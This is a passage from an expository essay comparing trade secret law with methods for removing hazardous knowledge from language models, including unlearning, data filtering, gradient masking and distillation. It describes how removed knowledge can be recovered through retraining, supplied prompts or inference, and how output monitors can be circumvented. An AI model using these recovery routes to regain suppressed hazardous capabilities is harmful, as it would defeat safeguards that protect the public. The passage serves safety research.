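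But a question about the continent uses the forgotten nationality as an intermediate step. A correct answer suggests that the nationality is still in the weights, or that the model learned the continent separately. Such an answer is weaker evidence of reconstruction than a correct answer about Ana and Ben, though it is just as unwelcome to a developer.

Several of these methods also damaged reasoning. In experiments by Wang, Fan and colleagues, NPO reduced a reasoning model's scores on two mathematics tests and a science test to zero. They then designed a version of RMU that also trains on worked reasoning to preserve the skill. In one of the comparisons by Qian and colleagues, the method that removed the most target knowledge halved Llama's score on a reasoning test, while RMU kept 99 per cent of the score but removed little of that knowledge. A model that can't reason won't deduce what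 it has forgotten, but few people would want to use it, and it could still output the names of Ana's and Ben's parents.

### A city that no document names

Induction works from many small clues, none of which gives the answer alone. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337". They trained GPT-3.5 to predict distances and directions between these cities and known ones at least 2,000 kilometres away, with some error added to the distances. Each distance places the unknown city on a circle around a known one. Two circles generally cross at two points, and a third distance shows which is right.

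The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each city. They then asked it what City 50337 was, with no examples in the prompt and no chance to write out its reasoning. On average, it named the right city 56 per cent of the time. It could also often pick out a typical local food, which takes a further step of inference.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on the results of single coin flips. A model has to combine at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent. The researchers could identify the coin from the model's probabilities for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4.

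The unknown city stands for a hazardous fact that a developer has deleted from the training data while leaving hints in other documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer such a fact in realistic cases, where the inference would be far more complex and the hints would be buried among irrelevant text. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that compared them, and today's models are much stronger than either. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but relying on the 2024 judgement now would be risky.

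A forget set normally contains documents that state the target, so it would not include hints like these. Under the strict definition that Yoon and colleagues favour, the model's inference would not count as a failure, because a filtered baseline trained on the same hints might have made it too. Adding the hints to the forget set would mean removing ordinary geography, because a developer who wanted to hide Paris would have to remove its distance from everywhere else.

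### Defining a tiger

A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (2024), by Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, illustrates this with a hypothetical model that represents animals by simple features. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is also big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras. A user can then explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

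If M is the original model, M′ the unlearned one and x a question about the forgotten subject, the claim is that some added text c will make

M′(c + x) ≈ M(x)

The argument also applies to a model that never saw the word "tiger" in training, so no unlearning method could avoid the problem by removing more of what the model learned about tigers. Removing "big" and "striped" would work, but then the model couldn't discuss zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, and they acknowledge that filters also have limits.

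The strength of this thought experiment depends on how much information the user has to supply. A user can easily supply a one-sentence definition, but someone who has to paste in a forty-page laboratory protocol already has the protocol, and the model only helps them follow it. That help could still matter a great deal to a novice, so removing the knowledge from the model makes misuse harder but not impossible.

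A model with access to a search engine may find the missing definition itself, even if the user doesn't know what is missing. The results from Detkov and colleagues suggest that it could then use what it found. When the facts were in the prompt, the three leading models correctly answered at least 94 per cent of questions that needed up to three facts.

### When rediscovery is lawful

Trade secret law mostly permits what deep unlearning tries to prevent. Under section 43 of the Restatement, independent discovery and the analysis of products on public sale are proper ways to learn a secret. A rival of the bakery with the soft rye loaf may buy one, test it in a laboratory, and bake trial loaves until one stays soft for a week. The American Law Institute also considers secrets that someone could reconstruct from references scattered through published material. The possibility of reconstruction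 does not excuse stealing the secret, but a person who actually pieces it together from those references is not liable. GPT-3.5 did roughly the same with City 50337.

Injunctions follow the same principle and should ordinarily last only until the defendant could have obtained the information properly. A court may estimate that time from how long a person of ordinary skill in the industry would need, and from how other competitors fared when they tried to do so. A defendant with a legitimate advantage may show that they would have obtained it sooner, so an exceptionally good baker might be free of the injunction earlier than an average one.

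The difficult case is a former employee who already knows the secret, since a court can hardly tell whether he has rediscovered it or remembered it. If that would make an order limited to the secret impossible to enforce, the American Law Institute allows a court to bar him from a particular project or business. He then loses some legitimate work to keep the secret safe, much as the model lost its knowledge of Ana's parents.

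Trade secret law can tolerate rediscovery because it protects owners against wrongful conduct and leaves competitors free to work out the secret themselves. It is less clear whether a private person should have to tolerate it. Suppose Ana asked for the deletion because Ben is in prison. If a chatbot works out the relationship and mentions it to her employer, she has lost what she wanted to protect, even though the sentence is no longer in the weights. Wu and colleagues would say that the model had not properly forgotten the relationship.

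On the other hand, the names of Ana's and Ben's parents may be public, and the employer could have drawn the same conclusion. Blocking the inference also means hiding facts about Clara and David, who made no request. A reasonable compromise would consider how much the model adds. Taking an obvious step from two public facts reveals little, but combining a hundred scattered hints into an unpublished home address amounts to disclosing it. A wrong inference can also do harm. If the chatbot confidently tells an employer that Ana is a prisoner's sister when she isn't, deleting true facts about her would not have prevented the error.

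Hazardous knowledge, such as a method for making a dangerous virus, is equally dangerous whether a model remembers it, deduces it or finds it online. Developers therefore have to test what the model can do with reasoning and search switched on, because it may still be able to deduce or find the knowledge even after they remove every target fact it stores.

Removal should work best for details that nobody could guess, such as an unexpected experimental result that was never published elsewhere. The model can't infer such a detail from anything else it knows, although a search could still find it if it is online. Removal should work worst for steps that a competent biologist could work out from textbooks. To stop a model from working those out, the developer would have to remove the textbook biology or the ability to reason with it, and medical students need the model to have both.

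## Is it better to keep the knowledge separate during training?

A firm can reduce the risk that employees will carry away its secrets by limiting what they learn. Many firms let staff see confidential information only if their work requires it, which security officers call need-to-know access. A pastry cook who has never seen the bakery's recipe for the soft rye loaf can't take it to a competitor, and no court will have to separate it from the cook's general skill. Limiting access also helps a firm that later sues, because it is one of the reasonable steps that the owner of a trade secret must take to protect it.

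Competitors use a similar precaution called a clean room. One team studies an existing product and writes a specification of what a new one has to do. A second team, whose members have never seen how the original works inside, builds the new product from the specification alone. The method became famous in the 1980s, when computer makers used it to write software that did the same job as IBM's without copying IBM's code. It protects better against copyright claims than against trade secret claims, because a former employee can still write a trade secret into the specification, and the second team will then use it unknowingly.

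A clean room can also provide evidence about work done outside it. In *NEC v. Intel*, a copyright case that a federal court in California decided in 1989, Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. NEC had an engineer without access to Intel's code write a version from a specification. His version, which served as a kind of filtered baseline, also resembled Intel's, and the court took this as strong evidence that the similarities between NEC's original microcode and Intel's came from the demands of the task.

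Clean provenance is easier to prove than forgetting because work leaves records, such as access logs, dated drafts and the specification itself. The defendants in *Diagcor* lost partly because they had no such notes. An employee who says he has forgotten a recipe can offer little except his word. A developer who left hazardous papers out of training can show an auditor the training data, whereas one who used unlearning to remove them can only report that no test has yet recovered the knowledge. The records aren't conclusive, since a stray copy may have reached the second team or the model.

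### Leaving the biology out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text filtered to remove the kind of biology that WMDP tests. The filter first checks each document for 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had drawn from the scientific papers in WMDP's forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, stay in the training data. A classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then scores the rest and removes those above a threshold. Building and running the filter added less than 1 per cent to the training compute.

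The models had 6.9 billion parameters. They trained first on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more worked questions. One version trained without any of the documents that the keyword list flagged. Another excluded the same documents in the first phase, but in the second it included some flagged documents that the classifier had cleared. Other text replaced the excluded documents, so both versions trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

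| Test | No filter | Keyword list only | Keyword list, with classifier in second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target biology, four options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Target biology, no options shown | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on the first three tests. When the models judged each answer separately, the filtered ones did about as well as guessing. When they saw the options together, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of that lead may come from skill at taking tests. On the original WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and O'Brien and colleagues had already discarded 405 questions that three other models could answer from the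 options alone.

The general scores barely moved, but the separate test of legitimate biology covered only school and college courses. O'Brien and colleagues left out virology because it overlaps so much with the target knowledge. RMU had reduced Zephyr and Yi to chance-level scores in virology, so the comparison that would matter most to a virologist is missing.

Filtering held up much better than unlearning when the researchers tried to train the knowledge in. They trained the models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of text from WMDP's forget set, and the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training. They also trained both kinds of model on harmless Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text, because harmless text can revive knowledge that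 is only hidden. The filtered models' scores on the target knowledge did not rise, because the Wikipedia text contained no virology for them to learn.

Ten thousand steps is still not much protection. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing time, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that missing information explains the slow recovery at all. They could erase or reverse the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models without changing the knowledge in either one.

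The filtered models could also use information they had never learned if it was supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and supplied the relevant abstract with each. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well, as the argument about defining a tiger would predict. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models fail even with the answer in the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied text.

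### What the filter threw away

A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. On a test collection, the keyword list had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent, so 56 of every 100 documents it flagged were harmless. It removed 8.42 per cent of the general web documents, or about 34.5 million out of 410 million.

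Nobody measured precision on the web text itself. The test collection was hard because it was full of ordinary biology papers and of web pages that the keyword list had already flagged. But O'Brien and colleagues also set the classifier to remove only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not. It then removed 0.94 per cent of the web documents, about a ninth of what the keyword list had removed, which suggests most of the 34.5 million were harmless.

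Even with the classifier's help, the filter removed some odd documents. Random samples include a review of the causes of Crohn's disease, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that Covid cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The programmer's question may have triggered the filter because virologists use "reverse engineering" in a different sense, to mean "reverse genetics".

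Trade secret law resolves doubtful cases in the employee's favor. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately did the opposite and removed text when in doubt. This is a reasonable choice, since failing to remove one paper may matter more to them than losing a thousand news stories. But they also removed medical papers, which contain adjacent knowledge that somebody will want.

### A reserved place for biology

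Selective gradient masking lets the model read everything, but steers what it learns from labelled text into weights that the developer will later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they trained on English Wikipedia. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Reserve some weights.** In each layer, they set aside 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units and one of the 32 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part.
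2. **Mask the gradients on biology.** The whole model reads a biology article, and the software computes a gradient for every weight. It then sets the gradient to zero for every weight outside the reserved part, so only the reserved weights change.
3. **Mask the forward pass on some other text.** For a tenth of the remaining articles, the software switches the reserved weights off while the model reads. The other weights have to learn to predict the text without them.
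4. **Train normally on the rest.** Every weight can change.
5. **Delete.** After training, the software sets the reserved weights to zero.

The reserved weights are θ_b, with gradient g_b, and the other weights are θ_o, with gradient g_o. For a biology article, training uses the gradient (g_b, 0) instead of (g_b, g_o). Deletion after training changes the model from (θ_b, θ_o) to (0, θ_o).

Shilov and colleagues include the fourth step, even though an article about chemistry may contain a good deal of biology, because they expect unlabelled biology to change the reserved weights more than the others once those weights have become useful for predicting biology. They measured this by training a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then deleting its Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After the deletion, the model was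 as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the remaining weights. With data filtering, all of it would have counted as leakage. The leakage also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

On Wikipedia, they compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology. The strict filter also removed everything on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and the environment. They then retrained each model on an even mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model that had learned from all of Wikipedia. For comparison, the original training data had about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7 per cent of 3.7 billion).

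| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn | Compared with RMU | Compared with the biology in the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million | 1 | 9% |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 6.5 times | 62% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 7.1 times | 67% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 7.1 times | 67% |

The model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed less than a tenth of the original amount, which is hard to explain unless most of the biology was still there. The others needed about two-thirds, which is closer to what one would expect from a model that is learning a subject for the first time but already has language and general knowledge to help. The weak filter and masking differ by only 8 per cent, or 25 training steps out of 350. Part of that gap may exist because masking leaves a slightly weaker model, since Shilov and colleagues found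 that the masked model's recovery eventually matched that of a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early.

The strict filter achieved the same resistance as masking by discarding three neighbouring fields along with biology. The masked model predicted text in those fields better than the strictly filtered model did, though not as well as the weakly filtered one. However, masking slowed the learning of everything else by the equivalent of losing 5 or 6 per cent of the training compute (the paper gives both figures).

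Masking provides weaker provenance than filtering, because the model was still trained on the biology. The developer can show that labelled articles directly changed only the weights that were later removed, but has to rely on experiments for everything the labels missed. Masking also changes both where knowledge is stored and how entangled it is, which complicated Wybitul and colleagues' experiment when they reused the method.

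In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave a model with 800 million parameters small extra modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and trained each module on its own subject. Switching a module off removes most of the model's knowledge of that subject, so a single training run can give users need-to-know access, with one version for virologists and another for everybody else. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results were close to those from training a separate filtered model for each purpose, and producing five versions took a fifth of the compute. The relearning test was mild, though, using about half a million tokens compared with 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' test.

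### Filtering words instead of pages

A web page about genetically modified crops may include a few sentences on hepatitis B vaccines. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered only the unwanted tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced those tokens.

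The placeholder version worked better. The largest model trained this way, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The placeholder model scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Its biology score fell slightly, and its scores in other non-medical sciences held steady. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

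The experiment also suggests an answer to Liu's question about what a model that never learned who Joe Biden is should say about him. A developer would want it to decline to answer, because most of the filtered models' replies to medical questions were fluent nonsense. They included the claim that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria" and a warning that dry lips could be a sign of cancer. Training a model to decline medical questions worked twice as well after token filtering with placeholders as it did on the unfiltered model, but after document filtering, the model began refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

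Rathi and Radford's relearning results are less favorable to document filtering than those of the Wikipedia experiment. Their document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many medical tokens as an RMU model to catch up with the unfiltered one, whereas their token-filtered model needed 13 times as many. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found something similar in a model with about a billion parameters, where 100,000 tokens of medical papers were enough to undo document filtering. The choice of test probably explains some of this. All these models had learned from web pages but were tested on how well they predicted the text of medical journals. Brief training on journal articles would improve those predictions by teaching the style, even if the model learned very little medicine.

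Glarou and Jaggi's own method keeps the document filter but also takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents every 50 training steps. This makes the model slightly worse at medicine while its knowledge is still forming. The largest model then needed 2.09 million medical tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised the figure only to 150,000. Their method also harmed the model's knowledge of biology less than RMU or token filtering did. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data, so somebody with a modest collection of papers could still undo the method's effect. The developer also loses the simple defence that the model was never trained on the documents.

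### Copying an unlearned model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make smaller and cheaper models, but Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to get a clean model from a contaminated one.

They first tested whether matching a filtered baseline's behaviour is enough to remove knowledge. They took a small model that had learned English and Korean and trained it to imitate a baseline that had learned only English, until the two gave almost identical outputs on both languages. They also trained a student with random weights to imitate the same baseline. When they then taught all three models Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. Two models can therefore behave alike while only one of them still has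 the knowledge from its earlier training.

This suggested a procedure much like a clean room. The developer first suppresses the target with ordinary unlearning, then trains a fresh student on the suppressed model's outputs. These outputs serve as the specification, containing the general ability but, if the suppression is good, very little of the target. The student was much harder to retrain than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as hard as a filtered baseline. As in a clean room, the result is worse if the specification contains too much of the target. In an arithmetic experiment meant to remove multiplication and division, RMU suppressed the target less well than another method and kept less of the addition and subtraction, and its student was also less resistant to retraining.

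Training a student from nothing costs about as much as training a new model. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is a set of random weights, β sets their scale, and α runs from 0 (no damage) towards 1 (almost nothing of the old model left). The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it has recovered 95 per cent of the retained ability. A larger α makes the target harder to relearn and the repair more expensive. At the strongest settings, the method matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas a filter has to judge every document.

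Those figures come from small models and artificial targets. On Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, the method made WMDP's biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to relearn but lowered MMLU scores by nearly 5 points, and several rival methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues attribute the loss to the short repair, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model's original training. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a full repair of a large model would avoid the loss.

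### What developers say they filter

By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned removing harmful content from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and complain that none of the companies explained precisely what they had removed, how much, how they had removed it, or how they had checked the result. In early 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading laboratories used "basic data filtering" for safety. They also cite an experiment, published by Anthropic in 2025, which found that filtering could suppress knowledge about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The experiment does not show that Anthropic trained its products on filtered data.

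A more recent example is *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of the safety work on its own model. The developer filtered out duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information. It promises "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" in future filtering, which implies that the current model had no filter aimed at a particular danger such as hazardous biology.

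These statements give outsiders very little to rely on. A company that used a clean room can persuade a court by producing the specification and the logs. A sentence in a technical report is more like a departing employee's assurance that he took nothing with him. Developers have some reason for secrecy, since a list of removed documents would help people find them, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs as a precaution. A developer could still publish its filter's error rates or let an independent auditor inspect the data in confidence.

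### Deciding before the model exists

All of these methods depend on somebody labelling the hazardous text, though distillation needs far fewer labels than the rest. Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their labels and found that a small rise in errors made filtering much less effective. A poor classifier could still do the job if they set it to remove far more text, provided that the model was large enough to learn the legitimate subjects from what remained. That remedy has a cost of its own. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a study of filters that remove low-quality text, found that sufficiently large models learned something useful even from data that such filters would discard. (Some accounts overstate the labelling problem a little. Shilov and colleagues attribute the precision of 44 per cent to O'Brien and colleagues' classifier, when it belongs to the cruder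 keyword list.)

The evidence also comes from models far smaller than the ones people use. The Wikipedia model was too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues could only measure how well it predicted biology articles. The trends so far are encouraging, since filtering, masking and modules all separated knowledge better in larger models, at least up to a few billion parameters. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that slip through, or from a few examples in a prompt.

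A more basic limitation is that a developer who filters has to choose the target before training begins, just as a firm has to decide who may see a secret before anyone sees it. If a new danger comes to light a year later, or Ana asks for a fact about her to be removed, filtering can help only if the developer trains the model again. O'Brien and colleagues' runs cost $476,000 in all for a few models that were small by the standards of 2025, and a leading developer's would cost far more. It is also hard to restore the filtered knowledge for a legitimate user. Masking and modules make this easier, because the developer can keep the full model and delete the reserved part only from the copies it releases.

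In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the problem by separating the knowledge after training. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. REX adds new experts and continues training with masked gradients, so that hazardous text changes only the new experts while general text maintains the old ones. The developer then removes the new experts and lightly applies RMU to suppress any hazardous knowledge that remains. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, removing the experts lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points.

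After a further 250 million tokens of ordinary training, the REX model's score on those questions rose only from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent. A model that had unlearned the same material with RMU went from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent, close to the original model's 83.2. However, Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back for the extra training and took them out again afterwards, so any hazardous knowledge the model picked up could collect in those experts. This is a fair test of what happens when a developer keeps improving a model before release. Somebody who downloads the public version would train it without those experts, and its resistance to regaining hazardous knowledge could be quite different.

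## What can be done when knowledge and skill do not separate?

When a secret can't be separated from an employee's general skill, American law usually lets the employee keep both. The employer has to isolate the secret. Dynamics Research could not, so Bicknell took everything he knew to his next job. Employers who want more protection have several options, most of which restrict something easier to observe than the use of knowledge, such as where a person works.

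### Barring the job

If a court expects an employee to use a secret in a new job, even if he promises not to, it can keep him out of that job for a time. Lawyers call this inevitable disclosure, and the leading opinion is Judge Flaum's in *PepsiCo, Inc. v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a senior manager in PepsiCo's drinks business, had accepted a similar job at Quaker, which made the rival sports drink Gatorade. He knew PepsiCo's plans for the coming year and had signed a confidentiality agreement but, as Seyfarth's *Inevitable Disclosure Still Not Settled* (2005) points out, not a non-compete agreement.

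PepsiCo did not have to prove that Redmond had used or revealed anything. Flaum reasoned that unless Redmond had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information", he would rely on PepsiCo's plans whenever he made decisions about Gatorade. The trial judge also did not trust Redmond or Quaker to avoid using the information, which counted against him. The order delayed his new job by five and a half months.

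The difficulty of separating knowledge helped the printer in *Holloway*, but here it hurt Redmond. The printer could hardly tell which parts of his knowledge belonged to his old employer. PepsiCo's plans were easy to identify, but Redmond still couldn't set them aside when he used his judgement.

Few courts have gone as far as Flaum did. *The Long Shadow Of Inevitable Disclosure* (Dogan and Slater, 2023) found that judges often mention the doctrine but rarely use it to block a job when no misuse has yet occurred. By its count, only a handful of states have clearly adopted the doctrine in that form, and only two have clearly rejected it. Workers in the other states can't be sure whether a new job will bring a lawsuit.

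California's Court of Appeal rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), in which a lock maker had tried to stop a sales executive from working for a rival. The court objected that the doctrine creates an "after-the-fact covenant not to compete" (quoted in FindLaw). According to WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law*, the court noted that the employee has not consented to this restriction and the employer has not paid for it.

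A narrower order lets the employee keep the new job and forbids only misuse. *Ex-Palantir staff can work at new rival but must not 'poach' more* (Speight, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge refused to stop former employees of Palantir, a software company, from working at a rival. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Palantir AI Workers Blocked From Poaching, Using Secrets* (2026) adds that three of them may not use Palantir's confidential information or try to recruit its staff. Palantir now has to find out whether they are obeying the order.

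### Non-competes and paid leave

An employer can avoid much of this uncertainty with a non-compete, in which the employee promises not to work for a competitor for a set period. Most American states enforce non-competes that are reasonable in length and area and protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets. California, North Dakota and Oklahoma enforce almost none. Other states protect lower earners. Illinois, for instance, has banned non-competes for people who earn $75,000 or less. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban almost all non-competes nationally in 2024, but a court in Texas struck down the rule and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

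A non-compete can keep people out of work even if they say they know no secrets. A trader at the investment fund Element argued that his six-month non-compete was unjustified because his job had involved no confidential information. He lost in arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Element Wins Non-Compete Fight With Squarepoint-Bound Trader*.

Paid leave is fairer to the worker. In Britain, employers often put departing staff on "garden leave", during which they are paid but work at neither the old job nor the new one. Massachusetts adopted a version in 2018, requiring non-competes to include at least half pay or some other agreed compensation. An employer that has to pay for the time away has a reason not to ask for more of it than the secret is worth.

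A current English case tests how much protection an employer can get beyond the leave it has paid for. Pierre Allain was a data scientist at Braunford, part of G-Research, a London firm that develops mathematical trading strategies. In March 2025 he accepted a job at a competitor, Citadel Securities, then resigned and went on twelve months' paid leave. Over the three days up to his resignation, he photographed confidential material on his work screen 1,087 times, using an iPad that Citadel had sent him as a welcome gift. More than 400 of the photographs concerned a strategy called Humber, and he had written that he could "replicate" it. He admits the copying but denies that the material amounts to trade secrets, and says he never passed it on.

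G-Research wants an injunction lasting two years after the leave ends. Allain's contract has no non-compete, so his lawyer argues that the injunction would leave the firm better off than if he had copied nothing.

The October 2025 ruling in *Braunford LLP & Anor v Pierre Allain* (Hodge, 2025) prepared the case for a trial due in February 2026. Judge Hodge did not rule on whether the information was a trade secret or whether G-Research should get its injunction. Much of the argument was about expert witnesses. Allain wanted an expert on five topics. Hodge refused four of them, including whether the information was common knowledge in the industry, which he thought the trial judge could decide from ordinary evidence. On the fifth, he allowed one expert for both sides, to consider whether the copied information would help a hypothetical competitor develop or duplicate a trading strategy and,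 if so, how much and for how long.

AI developers ask a similar question about hazardous knowledge when they test how much a model would help someone who lacks it. In Allain's case, the answer could limit any injunction, because information that no competitor could turn into a working strategy hardly justifies keeping him out of the industry for two years. The photographs are easier to deal with, since a court can order their deletion, but G-Research's lawyers are also worried about what he "can carry away in his head".

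Paid leave fully protects an employer only if the secret loses its value before the leave ends, as PepsiCo's plans for a single year presumably would. Allain argues in his defence that trading strategies gradually lose value, a process called "alpha decay", and that Humber would lose much of its value during his leave. G-Research says Humber will stay valuable for many years.

Citadel Securities told City AM that it withdrew Allain's job offer when it learned what he had done, according to *The compromising iPad photos that dragged a London quant trader to court*. If he loses the case, he may also have to pay G-Research's legal costs.

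### Agreements that never end

A confidentiality agreement looks milder than a non-compete because it lets the employee work anywhere. Hrdy and Seaman, in *Beyond Trade Secrecy*, argue that many such agreements have the same effect. They studied 446 agreements that had come to light in federal trade secret lawsuits, mostly between employers and employees:

- 97 per cent protected "confidential" information, a wider category than trade secrets.
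- 88 per cent prohibited the employee from using the information as well as disclosing it.
- 4 per cent made an exception for general skill, knowledge and experience.
- 93 per cent had no time limit. In an earlier study by Seaman, 86 per cent of non-competes lasted two years or less.

In one case, a securities trader agreed to keep secret all information "used or usable" in trading securities. Read literally, the agreement would have stopped him from trading for the rest of his life. When people sign such agreements at the start of a job, they can give up much of the freedom that trade secret law would have given them.

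The sample comes from lawsuits, and Hrdy and Seaman acknowledge that firms that sue may write unusually broad agreements. But those are the agreements courts have to rule on. Hrdy and Seaman propose that any agreement covering more than trade secrets should be unenforceable unless the employer proves that it protects information that is actually secret and does not work as a non-compete. Some states have moved in this direction. Under a 2022 Colorado law, for example, a confidentiality clause can't stop workers from disclosing knowledge that comes from their general training and experience, even if they gained it on the job.

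### What the employee knew at the time

Murphy's test would protect workers in another way. It makes liability for remembered information depend on the employee's state of mind when they use the information, which may be years after they learned it.

The difficult case is an engineer who remembers where she learned a formula but doesn't realise it was confidential. A court would have to ask whether she had reason to know. Murphy suggests looking at how precisely her agreement described the information, whether anyone discussed it with her when she left, and how long ago she left.

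He argues that employees couldn't reliably follow a stricter rule, because people often remember a fact long after they have forgotten its source and so can't check each idea against a list of former employers. The rule would also burden older workers and those who have changed jobs often the most. Companies seem to understand this when they are at risk themselves. When two businesses exchange secrets, their agreement may include a residuals clause, which lets the recipient use whatever its staff happen to remember.

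Murphy's argument is hard to apply to a model, which has no state of mind for a court to examine. Models also rarely have a reliable record of which document they learned something from. The test usually excuses people who don't know where a fact came from, so applying it literally to models would excuse almost any output.

One could instead ask what the people involved knew. A developer that keeps using the bakery's internal documents after the bakery complains has reason to know that they are confidential. Asking what the developer knew helps decide who should pay the bakery. It is less useful for hazardous biology, because a model can give dangerous help even if its developer did nothing wrong.

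### A developer's four choices

A developer that can't separate hazardous knowledge from legitimate knowledge has four main choices:

1. **Accept the hazard.** The model keeps everything, as the employee does under the law's default. This is easiest to defend when the information is widely available and the model adds little to it.
2. **Give up adjacent knowledge.** The developer unlearns or filters out enough to be fairly sure of catching the target, and loses some virology with it. This is like keeping Redmond out of a whole job to protect one year's plans.
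3. **Suppress outputs.** The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests or adds a filter that blocks the answers. This works only as long as nobody gets round it.
4. **Limit access.** Most people get a restricted version, and users whom the developer has vetted get the full one.

Developers can combine monitoring with selective access. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, describes automated monitors that check conversations about biology and block dangerous answers. It also announces a special access programme for life science and biodefence researchers. Institutions would get a less restricted version of the model if OpenAI judged their work beneficial and their safety and security controls strong enough.

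The court in *Braunford* also used limited access. The two sides could not argue about the disputed information without seeing it, so the court set up a "confidentiality club", which lets only named people see the material. Similarly, biosecurity researchers can hardly defend against a hazard that nobody will discuss with them.

The last two choices work only if the developer keeps control of the weights. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its filters and ignore the list of approved users. A developer who plans to publish the weights therefore has to either accept the hazard or give up adjacent knowledge. Giving up the knowledge works best if the developer decides to do so before training.

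The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to mitigate "systemic" risks, such as serious threats to public health, but it does not dictate a method. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, suggest unlearning as one way to do this. They accept that its technical problems could make other methods more attractive, such as further training to shape how the model behaves.

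### Who pays for a mistake?

Each response can be too weak or too strong, and different people pay for the two kinds of mistake.

| Response | Who loses if it allows too much | Who loses if it forbids too much |
|---|---|---|
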